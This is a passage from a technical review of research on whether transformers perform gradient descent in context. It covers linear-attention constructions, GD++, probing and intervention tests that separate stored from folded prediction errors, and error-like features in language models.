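Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to extending results from toy models to language models. Even if some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, ordinary pretraining on text may not produce them. The toy networks were trained on the same kind of regression prompt used to test them, while language models were not trained specifically for in-context learning.

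Two of their arguments are not decisive. They calculate that the key and query matrices of von Oswald and colleagues would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and find nothing close to this in the real model. But the zeros depend on the choice of axes, and the residual stream has no preferred axes. They also show that GPT-J, another language model, kept its in-context ability between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its weights continued to change. But many different weights can carry out the same computation.

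Shen and colleagues also argue from order. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result for any order of the examples, whereas language models are sensitive to order. They gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten orders, and the output probabilities varied much more than after finetuning with gradient descent or with two variants that process the examples in small batches. This counts against equivalence with finetuning, but not against gradient steps inside the forward pass, because a causal mask makes those steps depend on order too. In the worked example, the explicit two-layer network with a causal mask predicts 5.16, but it predicts 5.04 if the third example comes first.

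In the most direct test, Shen and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples for 200 passes and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those from in-context learning. The overlap was consistently smaller than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. On AGNews, a news classification dataset, finetuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 0.69. The gaps were similar when they finetuned only the value matrix of one layer, as a stand-in for the small model that a transformer might fit internally.

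Finetuning a value matrix on a language task is a weak stand-in for the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, which performs a different computation by keeping the value matrix fixed and changing the label slots. Shen and colleagues concede that they couldn't search all the possible sub-models. Deutch and colleagues trace the confusion to two meanings of "gradient descent". In Dai and colleagues' paper it means an update to the transformer's own weights, while in the toy research it means an update to a small linear model. The evidence against the first kind of update is good, but it has little bearing on the second.

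### A particular number in a particular place

The argument that the error is only the analyst's description depends on the analyst being free to choose the targets afterward. A construction with several layers removes this freedom, because the prompt fixes the labels, and the labels and the first layer's predictions together determine the residuals. Adding each of the second layer's values to the current prediction for its example then gives the target that the value implies.

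| Values in layer two | Implied targets |
|---|---|
| Stored residuals: −0.1, 0.9, 1.8 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Raw labels, in the folded network: 1, 2, 4 | 2.1, 3.1, 6.2 |
| Arbitrary: 5, −3, 1 | 6.1, −1.9, 3.2 |

After layer one, only the stored residuals give back the labels in the prompt. The raw labels imply targets that are not in the prompt, even though the folded network makes the same prediction. The scale of the values has to be fixed before this test, since the scores can absorb a constant factor. In layer one the raw labels trivially pass the test too, so the algebra for a single layer cannot distinguish the two.

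The claim that a network stores its error can therefore be false, and researchers can test it by measuring the label slots after layer one. For small networks trained on regression, they can also compare the trained weights with the constructed ones.

No comparable prediction exists yet for a pretrained language model. To make one, a researcher would have to specify the loss, the direction of the stream that holds an example's label, the model's current prediction for that example, and the value vector that should hold the difference between label and prediction. Neither Dai and colleagues' derivation nor the rank-one update supplies any of these, so for these models the gradient-descent reading remains a description of the output.

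## What trained linear-attention models learn

Several groups have compared the learned weights of small networks trained on regression with the constructed weights. Only some of their results, which people often cite as proof that transformers learn by gradient descent, bear on whether a network stores its errors. The one-layer results are the most complete, but they cannot settle that question.

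### One layer

In the main experiment of von Oswald and colleagues, each training prompt had ten examples and its own weight vector. Each example had ten input coordinates, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a noiseless label computed from that weight vector. The loss included only the prediction for the query. They trained a single layer of linear attention and compared it with the layer from Proposition 1, whose learning rate they had chosen to minimize the loss over 10,000 prompts.

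On 10,000 validation prompts, the two layers made almost the same predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues also recovered the weight vectors behind these predictions by differentiating each prediction with respect to the query input, and the two layers' vectors almost matched. When they made the inputs or the true weights larger than in training, the trained layer's loss rose just as that of gradient descent did.

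Different algorithms can give the same predictions, so they also compared the weights. They corrected for the constant factor that can be moved between the value and key-query matrices without changing the output, then averaged the trained and constructed matrices entry by entry. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers, which would be unlikely if the trained layer did a different calculation.

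Mahankali and colleagues, one of three groups that proved theorems about trained linear-attention models in 2023, showed why a single gradient step is the best that one layer can do. When the true regression weights are Gaussian and the labels are noisy, the ideal predictor is ridge regression. They rewrote the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's fitted weights and the ridge weights. Ridge regression needs a matrix inverse, which one layer cannot compute, so the optimum is the multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ that is closest to the ridge weights on average.

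Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others require a fixed matrix in front of the gradient, called a preconditioner. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, calculated the best one for noiseless labels. It is the inverse of

(1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I

where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and tr Λ is the sum of their variances. With many examples this is close to the inverse of Λ, while with few examples the second term matters more and shrinks the step. For independent inputs of variance 1 the preconditioner is just a learning rate of N/(N + d + 1), or 10/21 for ten examples in ten dimensions.

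Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that gradient flow reaches the optimum and ends at the same matrix, but their proof assumes a special starting point. The value matrix starts with a single non-zero entry, which copies labels to label slots, and the scores initially compare only inputs. Training therefore begins with the pattern of Proposition 1 in place and only has to find the numbers in it.

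#### Why these results cannot decide

A single layer that starts from zero weights uses only the labels, and what it writes into the examples' slots doesn't affect the loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that the prediction depends only on the row of the value matrix that writes to the label slot and the part of the scores that depends on the receiving token's input. The other weights, including the entries that would let a token's query vector read its own label, can take any value.

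Three one-layer networks all make the same prediction as one gradient step on the worked example, so they have the same training loss, which therefore cannot distinguish them.

| One-layer network | Slots of the three examples afterwards | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the prediction, and negates the output at the end | −0.1, 0.9, 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Adds the prediction, and leaves the output as it is | 2.1, 3.1, 6.2 | 3.3 |
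| As in the first row, but query vectors also read the label slot | −2.2, −3.3, −6.6 | 3.3 |

The second row is the network Zhang and colleagues analysed, since they did not negate the output. The third row breaks the label-slot identity, but this doesn't affect the query token because its label slot holds zero.

The layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained probably did write true residuals, but only because of two incidental choices. They negated the output and started from very small weights. Weight entries that don't affect the loss stay where they start, so the unwanted ones stayed near zero.

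One of their tests supports this. They applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, scaling its updates by 0.75, and it lowered the loss in step with gradient descent. (Without the scaling, both diverged.) Repetition works only if each pass leaves usable residuals for the next. For the network in the second row of the table, a second pass would move the prediction from 3.3 to 8.58, further from the least-squares answer of 5.5. So the trained weights could support a stored error, but the experimenters added the steps that use it.

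Later one-layer theory is much more detailed but does not change this. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) considers training tasks whose weight vectors all lie in a smaller subspace. The trained layer projects the usual sum Σ yᵢxᵢ onto that subspace, and two noise terms that depend on the training tasks perturb the result. The labels enter once, unmodified, and training affects only the matrix that multiplies the sum.

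### What GD++ does to the inputs and the slots

From two layers on, the networks of von Oswald and colleagues did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, and GD++ described them well. With the old values on the right, each GD++ layer makes two changes to every token:

x ← x − γ Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·x)

a ← a − s Σ aᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Here a is the content of the label slot and γ is a small positive number. Setting γ to zero gives plain gradient descent.

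The gain comes from directions in which the inputs vary little. Let C again be the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, and let λ be its eigenvalue in some direction, which is large if the inputs vary a lot in that direction. With noiseless labels, a gradient step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − sλ. If the eigenvalues are 6 and 1, a step size small enough for the first is too small for the second. Changing the inputs turns each eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, 6 becomes 0.96 and 1 becomes 0.81, so one step size works for both.

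Von Oswald and colleagues read γ off the weights of trained two-layer networks. For prompts with 25 examples, γ was 0.099, close to the optimum they calculated and just below 0.1, where the problem's conditioning worsens very quickly.

By Cheng and colleagues' identity, the label slots still hold residuals under GD++. The model behind them is still linear, because each layer multiplies every token's input by the same matrix, but it is not the model that gradient descent would have reached. In the worked example with s = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the slots after two layers are about −0.32, 0.68 and 1.37. These are the residuals for a weight of 1.316, whereas two plain steps give 1.54. (GD++ is slower here because with a single input coordinate there is no imbalance to correct.)

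### Tied layers have to store the error

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a recurrent, or tied, network, in which all layers share one set of weights. With two passes, it matched GD++ almost perfectly, both on prompts like those in training and on others. The weights also matched, since averaging them with those of a GD++ construction, using fitted values of s and γ, gave the same loss. In a network with three passes, the trained matrices looked like the construction on visual inspection. The key-query product was close to a multiple of the identity on the inputs, and the product that writes to the stream had equal entries for the inputs and a separate entry for the label.

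This is the best evidence that any trained network stores its errors, and the architecture gives an independent reason to expect it. The argument is an inference, not a published theorem. It assumes that all layers share their weights, that each token has one label slot and no spare coordinates, and that the mask lets every token receive updates. The output comes from the query's label slot, so some layer must write label information there. Since all the layers are identical, the first layer must do so too. It applies the same matrices to the examples as to the query, so it also changes the examples' label slots, and by the identity their new contents are residuals. The second layer has the same value matrix, so it reads these residuals.

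Each condition is necessary. The folded network with one head per layer also has identical layers, but it accumulates its prediction in a separate slot and never changes the labels. A mask that let only the query token receive updates would leave the labels unchanged too. The identity requires that query vectors ignore the label slot. Nothing enforces this in a one-layer network, but with two passes a violation would disrupt the second pass, so the loss penalises it. In the trained weights that von Oswald and colleagues plotted, the query vectors do ignore the label slot.

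The tied networks in these experiments had no spare coordinates for the alternative solution, so the results show only that training finds the stored solution when the alternative is unavailable.

### Untied layers may fold it

The evidence is weaker for networks with different weights in each layer, as most transformers have. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear-attention networks with five separate layers. GD++ again reproduced their behaviour almost perfectly when each layer had its own s and γ, for a total of ten fitted numbers. But averaging the weights no longer worked, except for some random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues attributed this to scale factors that can move between layers, and left the search for a better correction to future work. Far from the training range, the match in behaviour was also worse than for the tied networks.

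The fit to GD++ doesn't rule out a folded solution, because GD++ with separate step sizes includes one as a special case. If the step size s is zero in the first four layers, those layers change only the inputs, and the fifth layer applies its scores to the original labels. The fit is evidence for a stored error only if the fitted values of s in the early layers are clearly above zero.

There is some reason to expect that they are. Call the eigenvalue as layer k sees it λₖ. With noiseless labels, the fraction of the error left after K layers is

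(1 − s₁λ₁)(1 − s₂λ₂) … (1 − s_Kλ_K)

A layer that does not change the labels has s = 0 and contributes a factor of 1. Making its s slightly positive lowers that factor below 1 in every direction. The other factors stay the same because the λₖ depend only on the inputs, so the average loss falls. A GD++ network containing a layer with s = 0 is therefore never at a minimum of the loss unless the loss is already zero, and training will tend to push that layer towards writing residuals.

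How strong is the push? Take two layers and eigenvalues of 6 and 1 again.

| Two layers | Step sizes | γ | Error left, eigenvalue 6 | Error left, eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 4% | 64% |
| GD++, residuals stored | 0.2, 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 8.7% |
| GD++, folded | 0, 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.6%, overshot | 10.9% |

Most of the improvement over gradient descent comes from changing the inputs, and the folded network also gets this improvement. Storing the residuals adds a modest amount. Trained networks of this width should therefore store residuals, but they may depend on them only a little, and a network whose training stopped early might hardly use them.

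The argument also applies only to narrow networks. When a network is wide enough for the exact folded solution, the loss does not favor either one.

### Stationary points and the patterns they assume

Results for several layers are weaker than those for one. Ahn and colleagues proved that with two layers, independent Gaussian inputs and symmetric matrices, the best network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For deeper networks, they showed only that the loss becomes arbitrarily flat within a family of networks that take gradient steps preconditioned by the inverse covariance. They also proved that the loss can have other flat points.

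These results assume a pattern for the weights. In the first version, the value matrix has a 1 in the label entry and zeros everywhere else. Every layer with any effect therefore writes to the label slots, so the theorem identifies the best network among those that store their errors and doesn't compare them with folded ones. In the second version, the value matrix may also move inputs, and the stationary points become GD++ when the inputs have equal variance. The label entry is still 1, so a layer can't change the inputs without changing the labels, except in the limit where the scores become tiny and the value matrix's input entries become huge.

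Ahn and colleagues trained three layers on prompts with ten examples in five dimensions, using the second pattern. The loss fell almost to zero, the matrices approached the predicted form, and the scores grew with depth. Because the label entry is fixed, the size of the scores is the step size, so the early layers changed the labels relatively little and the last layer made most of the change. Ahn and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the inputs being better conditioned by the time they reach the last layer. Growth with depth also brings the model closer to a folded network, and the step sizes 0.2 and 1.1 in the table increase in the same way.

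Cheng and colleagues extended the theorems to softmax and ReLU attention and to labels that are nonlinear functions of the inputs. In their more general setting, the label entry r is free in every layer, so a layer may set it to zero and change only the inputs. Their theorem allows folding but does not establish which values of r training tends to produce. In experiments with three layers and 30 examples, they tracked the parts of the weights that act on inputs. In most cases these approached the predicted form, although a few levelled off at a distance of about 0.2, where 0 is a perfect match. These measurements do not include r, the entry that matters for a stored error.

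For prompts in which each input and each label has its own token, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found critical points at which the first layer uses position information to join each input to its label and the remaining layers run GD++. The first layer can also transform the inputs, but it leaves the label values unchanged. An L-layer network therefore takes L − 1 gradient steps. Its second layer still works with raw labels, so the network needs at least three layers before any layer can read a true residual. This agrees with the earlier finding of von Oswald and colleagues that two layers on separate tokens match a single gradient step.

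Dong and colleagues also added a blank token between input and label to imitate the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold". In their analysis, the first layer fills the blanks with weighted sums of the examples. For a linear task, a weighted sum of examples is also a valid example, so later layers would process it like any other and leave its residual in its slot. A network could then hold several different weighted sums of the original examples' residuals.

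### When a second layer has anything to read

Whether the stored residuals help depends on the training prompts. Bordelon and colleagues, whose theory assumes stored residuals, show that a model with L tied layers, trained on independent inputs of equal variance, reaches the same loss as L gradient steps at the best possible step size. Extra depth helps when the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions, but not when prompts are very long.

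The same happens for any covariance that stays fixed across all training prompts. The network learns the inverse covariance in its weights, and with enough examples the first layer removes the whole error. The residuals are then zero, so the later layers add nothing.

Such a network is brittle, and the stored residuals can make this brittleness worse. Suppose one input direction had variance 1 in training and has variance 2.5 in a new, very long prompt. The first layer overshoots, leaving −1.5 times the original error in that direction. The second layer uses those residuals and overshoots again, leaving 2.25 times the original error. At variance 1.5, the two layers leave −0.5 and then 0.25 times the original error, so the second layer reduces the error left by the first.

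When the input covariance is rotated at random from one prompt to the next, no fixed matrix fits every prompt. Bordelon and colleagues show that depth then reduces the loss even with unlimited examples. This is the setting in which a network needs the residuals after the first layer, which suggests that experiments on stored errors should use it. Most of the early work used one input distribution throughout, and such prompts are a poor choice for these experiments if they are also long.

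### Least squares, Newton's method and the sceptics

Garg et al. and Akyürek et al. trained larger transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, that came close to least squares. Mahankali et al. summarise the evidence for noisy labels as showing that transformers with enough capacity learn to match ridge regression. Neither result shows whether the network uses a prediction error.

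How quickly predictions improve with depth may look more promising. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares trained transformers with Newton's iteration. A method with second-order convergence roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step, whereas gradient descent adds a roughly constant number. The Newton networks described earlier leave the labels unchanged, so one might take fast convergence as a sign of folding.

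A network that beats gradient descent by a wide margin may still be writing a residual into its residual stream at every layer, because GD++ stores residuals and can also be fast. Each time a GD++ layer transforms the inputs, each eigenvalue of their covariance matrix becomes a cubic function of its previous value. The error left after three layers is therefore a polynomial of degree 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 in the original eigenvalue, and plain gradient descent needs 13 steps to produce a polynomial of that degree.

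Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, doubt that such networks run a regression algorithm. They trained more than 30 softmax transformers, with up to 18 layers, on functions of the form ax + b. Inputs and coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, and errors on prompts drawn the same way were close to zero. A model with 12 layers and 8 heads had a mean squared error of 2.9 when the coefficients had a standard deviation of 5, and 73.5 when it was 10. Averaging the labels of the three nearest examples gave an error of only about 4 at a standard deviation of 10. The models' predictions also stayed within limits that were often near the largest and smallest values seen in training.

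A model that implements gradient descent can still fail outside its training range. A step size tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 is too large for bigger inputs, and von Oswald and colleagues saw gradient descent break down on them. But in this test Naim and colleagues kept the inputs the same and enlarged only the coefficients, which multiplies every label by the same factor. Gradient descent, GD++, ridge regression and least squares are all linear in the labels, so their error would remain a constant fraction of the error from always predicting zero. For the 12-layer model, this fraction rose from about 0% to 6% and then to 37%.

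Outside their training range, these transformers follow neither the stored nor the folded solution, because both solutions are linear in the labels and the transformers' predictions are not. Within that range, either solution could be a good approximation. Naim and colleagues conclude that the models do not use linear regression. This conclusion is too strong for the range in which the models are accurate, because the evidence there consists of outputs and a map of attention weights in the last layer. Their results also do not apply to the small linear-attention networks. If the scores in those networks ignore the labels, the prediction is linear in the labels by construction and cannot reach a limit.

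## Tests that can tell a stored error from a folded one

The stored and folded networks in the running example give the same output on every prompt, so a researcher can tell them apart only by looking inside them or, better, by altering something there and predicting how much the output will change.

### Three tests on the running example

The simplest test is to change the label of example 1 and see whether example 3's token changes after layer one. In the stored network it does, because layer one subtracts a prediction from every label slot, and that prediction depends on all the labels. Label 1 enters example 3's slot with the coefficient −0.1×(1×2) = −0.2, so raising the label from 1 to 2 lowers the slot from 1.8 to 1.6. In the folded network, layer one changes only the inputs, so example 3's label slot stays at 4 whatever label 1 is. The measurement has to be made between the layers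 because after layer two the coefficient is −0.28 in both networks, if the folded one writes its output to the label slots.

Dependence shows what layer one wrote, but not whether layer two reads it. One can test this by adding 1 to example 3's label slot between the layers and then running layer two. The prediction rises by 0.6 in the stored network, which multiplies the slot by s(x₃·u) = 0.1×6, and by 0.84 in the folded network, which multiplies it by the full effective label weight.

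Another test is to block all attention among the examples, including each example's attention to itself, while the query token still attends to all of them. In the stored network, the example slots then stay at 1, 2 and 4, and layer two repeats layer one's step. The output is 6.6 instead of 4.62, well past the least-squares answer of 5.5. The folded network still outputs 4.62, because its query token needs only the raw inputs and labels. The block has to include each example's attention to itself, because otherwise each example corrects for its own label alone, and the stored network outputs 5.55.

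The table adds the other folded network from earlier, in which every token, examples included, keeps a running prediction next to its untouched label.

| Network | Effect of label 1 on example 3's token after layer one | Rise in output when label slot 3 rises by 1 between the layers | Output with attention among examples blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | −0.2, in the label slot | 0.6 | 6.6 |
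| Folded, labels used once | 0 | 0.84 | 4.62 |
| Folded, running prediction | +0.2, in the prediction slot | 0.24 | 4.62 |

The last row shows how the dependence test can mislead. That network's example tokens depend on each other's labels, so anyone who looked at the whole token without knowing which coordinate was which would wrongly conclude that the network stores the error. Blocking gives the right answer because no layer reads the examples' running predictions.

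The overwriting test has a different weakness. Its responses of 0.6 and 0.84 tell the networks apart only if the step size is known, since a stored network whose second step uses s = 0.14 also responds by 0.84. This can be avoided by changing label 3 in the prompt by 1 but resetting the example tokens between the layers to their values without the change. The output then moves only through what the query token picked up in layer one, which is 0.6 in the stored network. Adding the 0.6 from overwriting gives 1.2, but changing the label in the prompt without the reset moves the output by only 0.84. The corrections that layer one made to the example slots account for the 0.36 difference. In both folded networks the two parts add up to the full 0.84, as 0 + 0.84 and 0.6 + 0.24, because layer two reads no corrections.

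Overwriting cannot distinguish a stored residual from one that a layer computes in passing. In Bai and colleagues' network, layer two recomputes the residuals from the labels, so adding 1 to label 3 between the layers also moves the output by 0.6. It helps to check how example 3's token depends on label 1. As label 1 changes, the token's label slot stays at 4, while its copy of the weight estimate rises by 0.1 for each unit added to label 1.

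If blocking leaves the output unchanged, that rules out a stored error, but a changed output can have other causes. In a GD++ network that folds, layer one shrinks the inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. Blocking stops the examples' inputs from shrinking, which raises the output by 43% in the worked example with γ = 0.05, even though no residual exists. When inputs and labels have separate tokens, blocking would also stop each label from joining its input, so the block should start only after the layer that joins them.

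### What probes have found in regression transformers

Most of the internal evidence on trained regression networks comes from probes, small models that researchers train to recover a chosen quantity from a frozen network's activations. Akyürek and colleagues probed transformers trained on four-dimensional problems for the moment vector, Σ yᵢxᵢ (11 in the worked example), and the least-squares weight vector.

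Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and for every number of examples seen so far. Each probe takes a weighted average of the activations at all positions in the prompt and passes it through either a linear map or a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The probe learns position weights that do not depend on the input, so the weights show where in the sequence the information is.

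Both quantities were hard to recover from the input layer and easy to recover deep in the network. The moment vector became decodable at about layer 7 and the weights at about layer 12. The small network decoded them better than the linear map did, so the transformer apparently encodes both quantities non-linearly, unlike the hand-built constructions. With few examples, the information was mainly in the token of the latest label. With more than four, it was spread evenly over the label tokens after the fourth.

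A probe with 512 hidden units might compute the weights itself from a transformer's activations. To check this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a control network on prompts that all used the same weight vector, with every entry 1, so it never had to learn from the examples. They then gave it prompts with random weights and probed it the same way. These probes did much worse, so most of the success on the main network comes from something that network computes.

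What the network computes could still fit almost any of the candidate algorithms. Gradient descent from zero uses the moment vector in its first step, and ridge regression multiplies it by an inverse matrix, so both fit the order in which the moment vector and the weight vector appear. The location of the weight vector is a little more informative. A probe can read it mostly from a single label token, whereas no token ever holds it in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. This makes the network closer to those that store the weight vector explicitly, in which a residual is at most an intermediate result.

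The residual was not among the targets. It would have been an awkward target, because the least-squares residuals are all zero on a noiseless problem with at least as many examples as dimensions, leaving nothing to decode. The residual partway through the fitting would be a useful target, but its value depends on the algorithm and step size the researcher assumes. In the worked example, the residual of example 3 after one step is 1.8 with s = 0.1 and 0.33 with s = 1/6.

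#### An intervention on the weight

With a single input variable, the weight is one number, which makes it easier to edit. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 numbers per token, on the task y = wx. The larger models tended to encode w linearly, a few encoded w², and many of the smaller ones did not encode w at all. To test whether the models used w, they fitted a map from w and w² back to the activations and used it to edit the activations as though w were 0.5 in every prompt.

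The edit changed the predictions as intended in 4 of the 25 models, worked partially in 5, and failed in 16. Where a model had encoded the square of the weight, the outputs showed both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the model had lost the sign. This is strong evidence that a few of these models use an internal estimate of the weight. Such a model does not need a stored residual, though it might compute one while estimating the weight.

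The 16 failures have no single explanation, but Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of why a good model may not contain w. Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new input x₂, the right answer is y₁x₂/x₁. A network can compute w as y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, or it can compute x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁. The second route is a simple folded solution, since x₂/x₁ is the effective label weight and depends only on the inputs. Probing for w or editing it would fail on this route.

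### A residual that only the probe computes

Recovering the residuals perfectly with a probe after layer one would be little evidence that a trained network stores them. In the folded network with the running prediction, the example tokens after layer one hold the labels 1, 2 and 4 and the predictions 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2. A linear probe with a weight of +1 on the label and −1 on the prediction returns the exact residuals, −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8, and would do so on every prompt, even though layer two never subtracts the prediction from the label.

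A control network does not solve this problem. It shows that the probe's success depends on what the main network computes, which is true here because the main network computes the predictions.

Editing along the direction that the probe found is better, but it can also mislead. Several edits raise the decoded residual of example 3 by 1. Adding 1 to its label slot raises the output by 0.24, while subtracting 1 from its prediction slot has no effect. The smallest edit, which raises the label slot by a half and lowers the prediction slot by a half, raises the output by 0.12. A researcher who tried only this edit would see the output move in the expected direction and might conclude that the network uses the error. If layer two really subtracted the prediction slot from the label, all three edits would have the same effect, so it is worth trying more than one. The size of the effect also matters,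 because one step of gradient descent with s = 0.1 would raise the output by 0.6.

Probes can also decode variables that a trained network does not use. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tested a small transformer trained on arithmetic, whose answers do not depend on the variable b². Linear and non-linear probes nevertheless recovered b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing, which learns a binary mask to pick out the part of the network that computes a variable, reached only 54.9%. An erasure test, which removes the information a probe has found and checks whether the network still works, also gave the wrong answer. Erasing b² lowered test accuracy, as if the network needed it. Erasure also removes anything else that lies along the same directions, so in the running example, erasing the decoded residual would damage the labels too.

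One precaution is to erase random directions for comparison. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does this for probes of bracket nesting depth, using random subspaces of the same rank in the same layer. This controls for general damage to the network, but random directions are unlikely to overlap with the labels as much as the probe's direction does.

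#### When an edit fails

Probes can also err in the other direction, so that an edit has no effect even though the network does use the variable. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the way researchers usually fit linear probes. Split the activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The probe's weight on a component is then

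(covariance with the target) / (variance along the component + λ/n)

where n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. Almost every direction has some small covariance with the target, if only by chance, and where the variance is tiny the division makes the weight enormous. The probe then points mostly along directions that the network hardly uses.

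They compared three ways of finding a direction in two networks. One network was a four-layer transformer that predicts the output of a small random process, and the target was the probabilities of the process's three hidden states. The other was Llama-2-7B, and the target was people's years of birth. Distributed Alignment Search searches for the direction that gives the right output after an edit, regardless of how well it decodes the target.

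| Direction from | Decoding error, small transformer | Error after editing, small transformer | Decoding error, Llama-2-7B | Error after editing, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The least-squares probe decodes best but is by far the worst for editing. In Llama, its edits did no better than making no edit. In the small transformer, its directions were almost perpendicular to those found by Distributed Alignment Search. A failed edit along a least-squares direction would therefore be very poor evidence that a regression network folds its error rather than storing it.

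Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty that gives the best results after editing. This matters more than usual for residuals because they shrink as the fit improves, so a fixed heavy penalty could hide them. If the labels in the worked example were noiseless, each layer would multiply every residual by 0.4 and its variance by 0.16. After four layers, the variance would be less than a thousandth of its original value. Ridge regression gives little weight to a direction that varies so little, even if the next layer reads it.

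### Error signals in language models

The best evidence for an error signal in a pretrained language model comes from reinforcement learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal that tracks the temporal-difference error in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and ordinary softmax attention. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on activations from the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

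In the first task, the model chose left or right twice per episode and received a reward after the second choice. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven episodes, and often found the best policy. Of the simple learning models fitted to its choices, Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, described them better than a model that considers only immediate rewards and much better than one that repeats past choices. The fitted Q-learning model gave an error for each step, and a feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with these errors.

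This fixes the target before anyone looks at the activations, which Dai and colleagues did not do when they interpreted value vectors. However, the direction comes from searching all the features of 80 autoencoders for the best match. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained, and a feature that tracked only rewards would also correlate with the error, because the reward is part of it. But the feature jumped when the rules changed in the middle of a run and when the model landed in an unexpected state. This resembles the dependence test, since the response to an event varies with what came before it.

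The edits support the claim that the feature matters. When Demircan and colleagues set it to zero, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Its choices did not become less like Q-learning when they instead zeroed the feature that correlated least with the error in the same layer. Multiplying the error feature by −10 made later layers match values and errors less closely.

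Two more tasks gave similar results. In one, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a 5×5 grid, and did so better when the prompt gave true rather than random rewards. The best features correlated with the agents' errors at 0.75 or more. Zeroing four of these features, each in a different layer, clearly hurt the predictions, while zeroing control features hardly changed them.

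The last task had no rewards. The model read a random walk on a graph of 15 nodes and predicted the next node. The error in this task concerns which nodes the walk will visit, and one feature matched it at 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simple measure of surprise at the next node. Zeroing the feature in layer 64 lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. This is a large drop, because each node has at least four neighbours and even a perfect predictor could not get much above 25%. The match to the error recovered within a few layers of the edit, but the match to the learned structure of the graph recovered less well. The model may compute the error in more than one place, or recompute it, as networks with transient errors do.

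These results go well beyond linear attention, showing that a model with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, trained only to predict text, carries something error-like in its residual stream and that later layers depend on it. The evidence that those layers use it *as an error* is weaker, because zeroing any feature useful for the task would hurt performance. The feature that correlates least with the error is also a weak control, and one that tracks only the reward would be much stronger. A sharper test, modeled on the overwriting test, would raise the feature by a known amount after a choice and check that the model's preference for that choice rises by about the amount the fitted learning rate implies. Demircan and colleagues note that their autoencoders are specific to each task, that they studied one language model, and that they do not know which circuit produces the feature.

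An error signal depends on the model's prediction as well as the reward, so a signal that follows rewards is not enough to show a stored error. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Qwen3-32B wrote several responses to a creative writing task, each followed by a score of 1 or 10. Many attention heads in the last 32 layers attended more to the responses with high scores, and others attended more to those with low scores. This attention correlates with a label in the prompt, and a network that only averages its past successes would produce the same correlation without predicting the score.

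#### An error that the model carries but does not act on

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found a case in which the error is present in the activations and can be edited, but does not produce the behaviour it should. They studied structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recently encountered sentence structure. After "I gave the ball to the child", both people and language models become more likely to use that structure again instead of the one in "I gave the child the ball". The effect is stronger when the verb rarely takes the structure. The same researchers had earlier found this in language models and taken it as a sign that the models learn from prediction errors.

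Zhou and colleagues recorded Llama models' activations at the verb after several priming sentences, averaged them into a steering vector, and added it to the activations for a new, unprimed sentence. In a 40-layer model, the vector shifted the choice of structure in the expected direction from layer 15 onward. They also defined a signed error as the verb's usual preference for the "to" structure (from 0 to 1), minus 1 if the priming sentence had this structure and minus 0 if it did not. For a verb that takes the "to" structure 20% of the time, a priming sentence with "to" gives an error of −0.8.

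They fitted a regression to find this error in the vectors and then edited it. From layer 15 on, the edits changed the model's preferences much as error-driven learning predicts. But unedited vectors from verbs that already favoured the "to" structure pushed the model further towards it than vectors from verbs that did not, which is the opposite of what an error would do.

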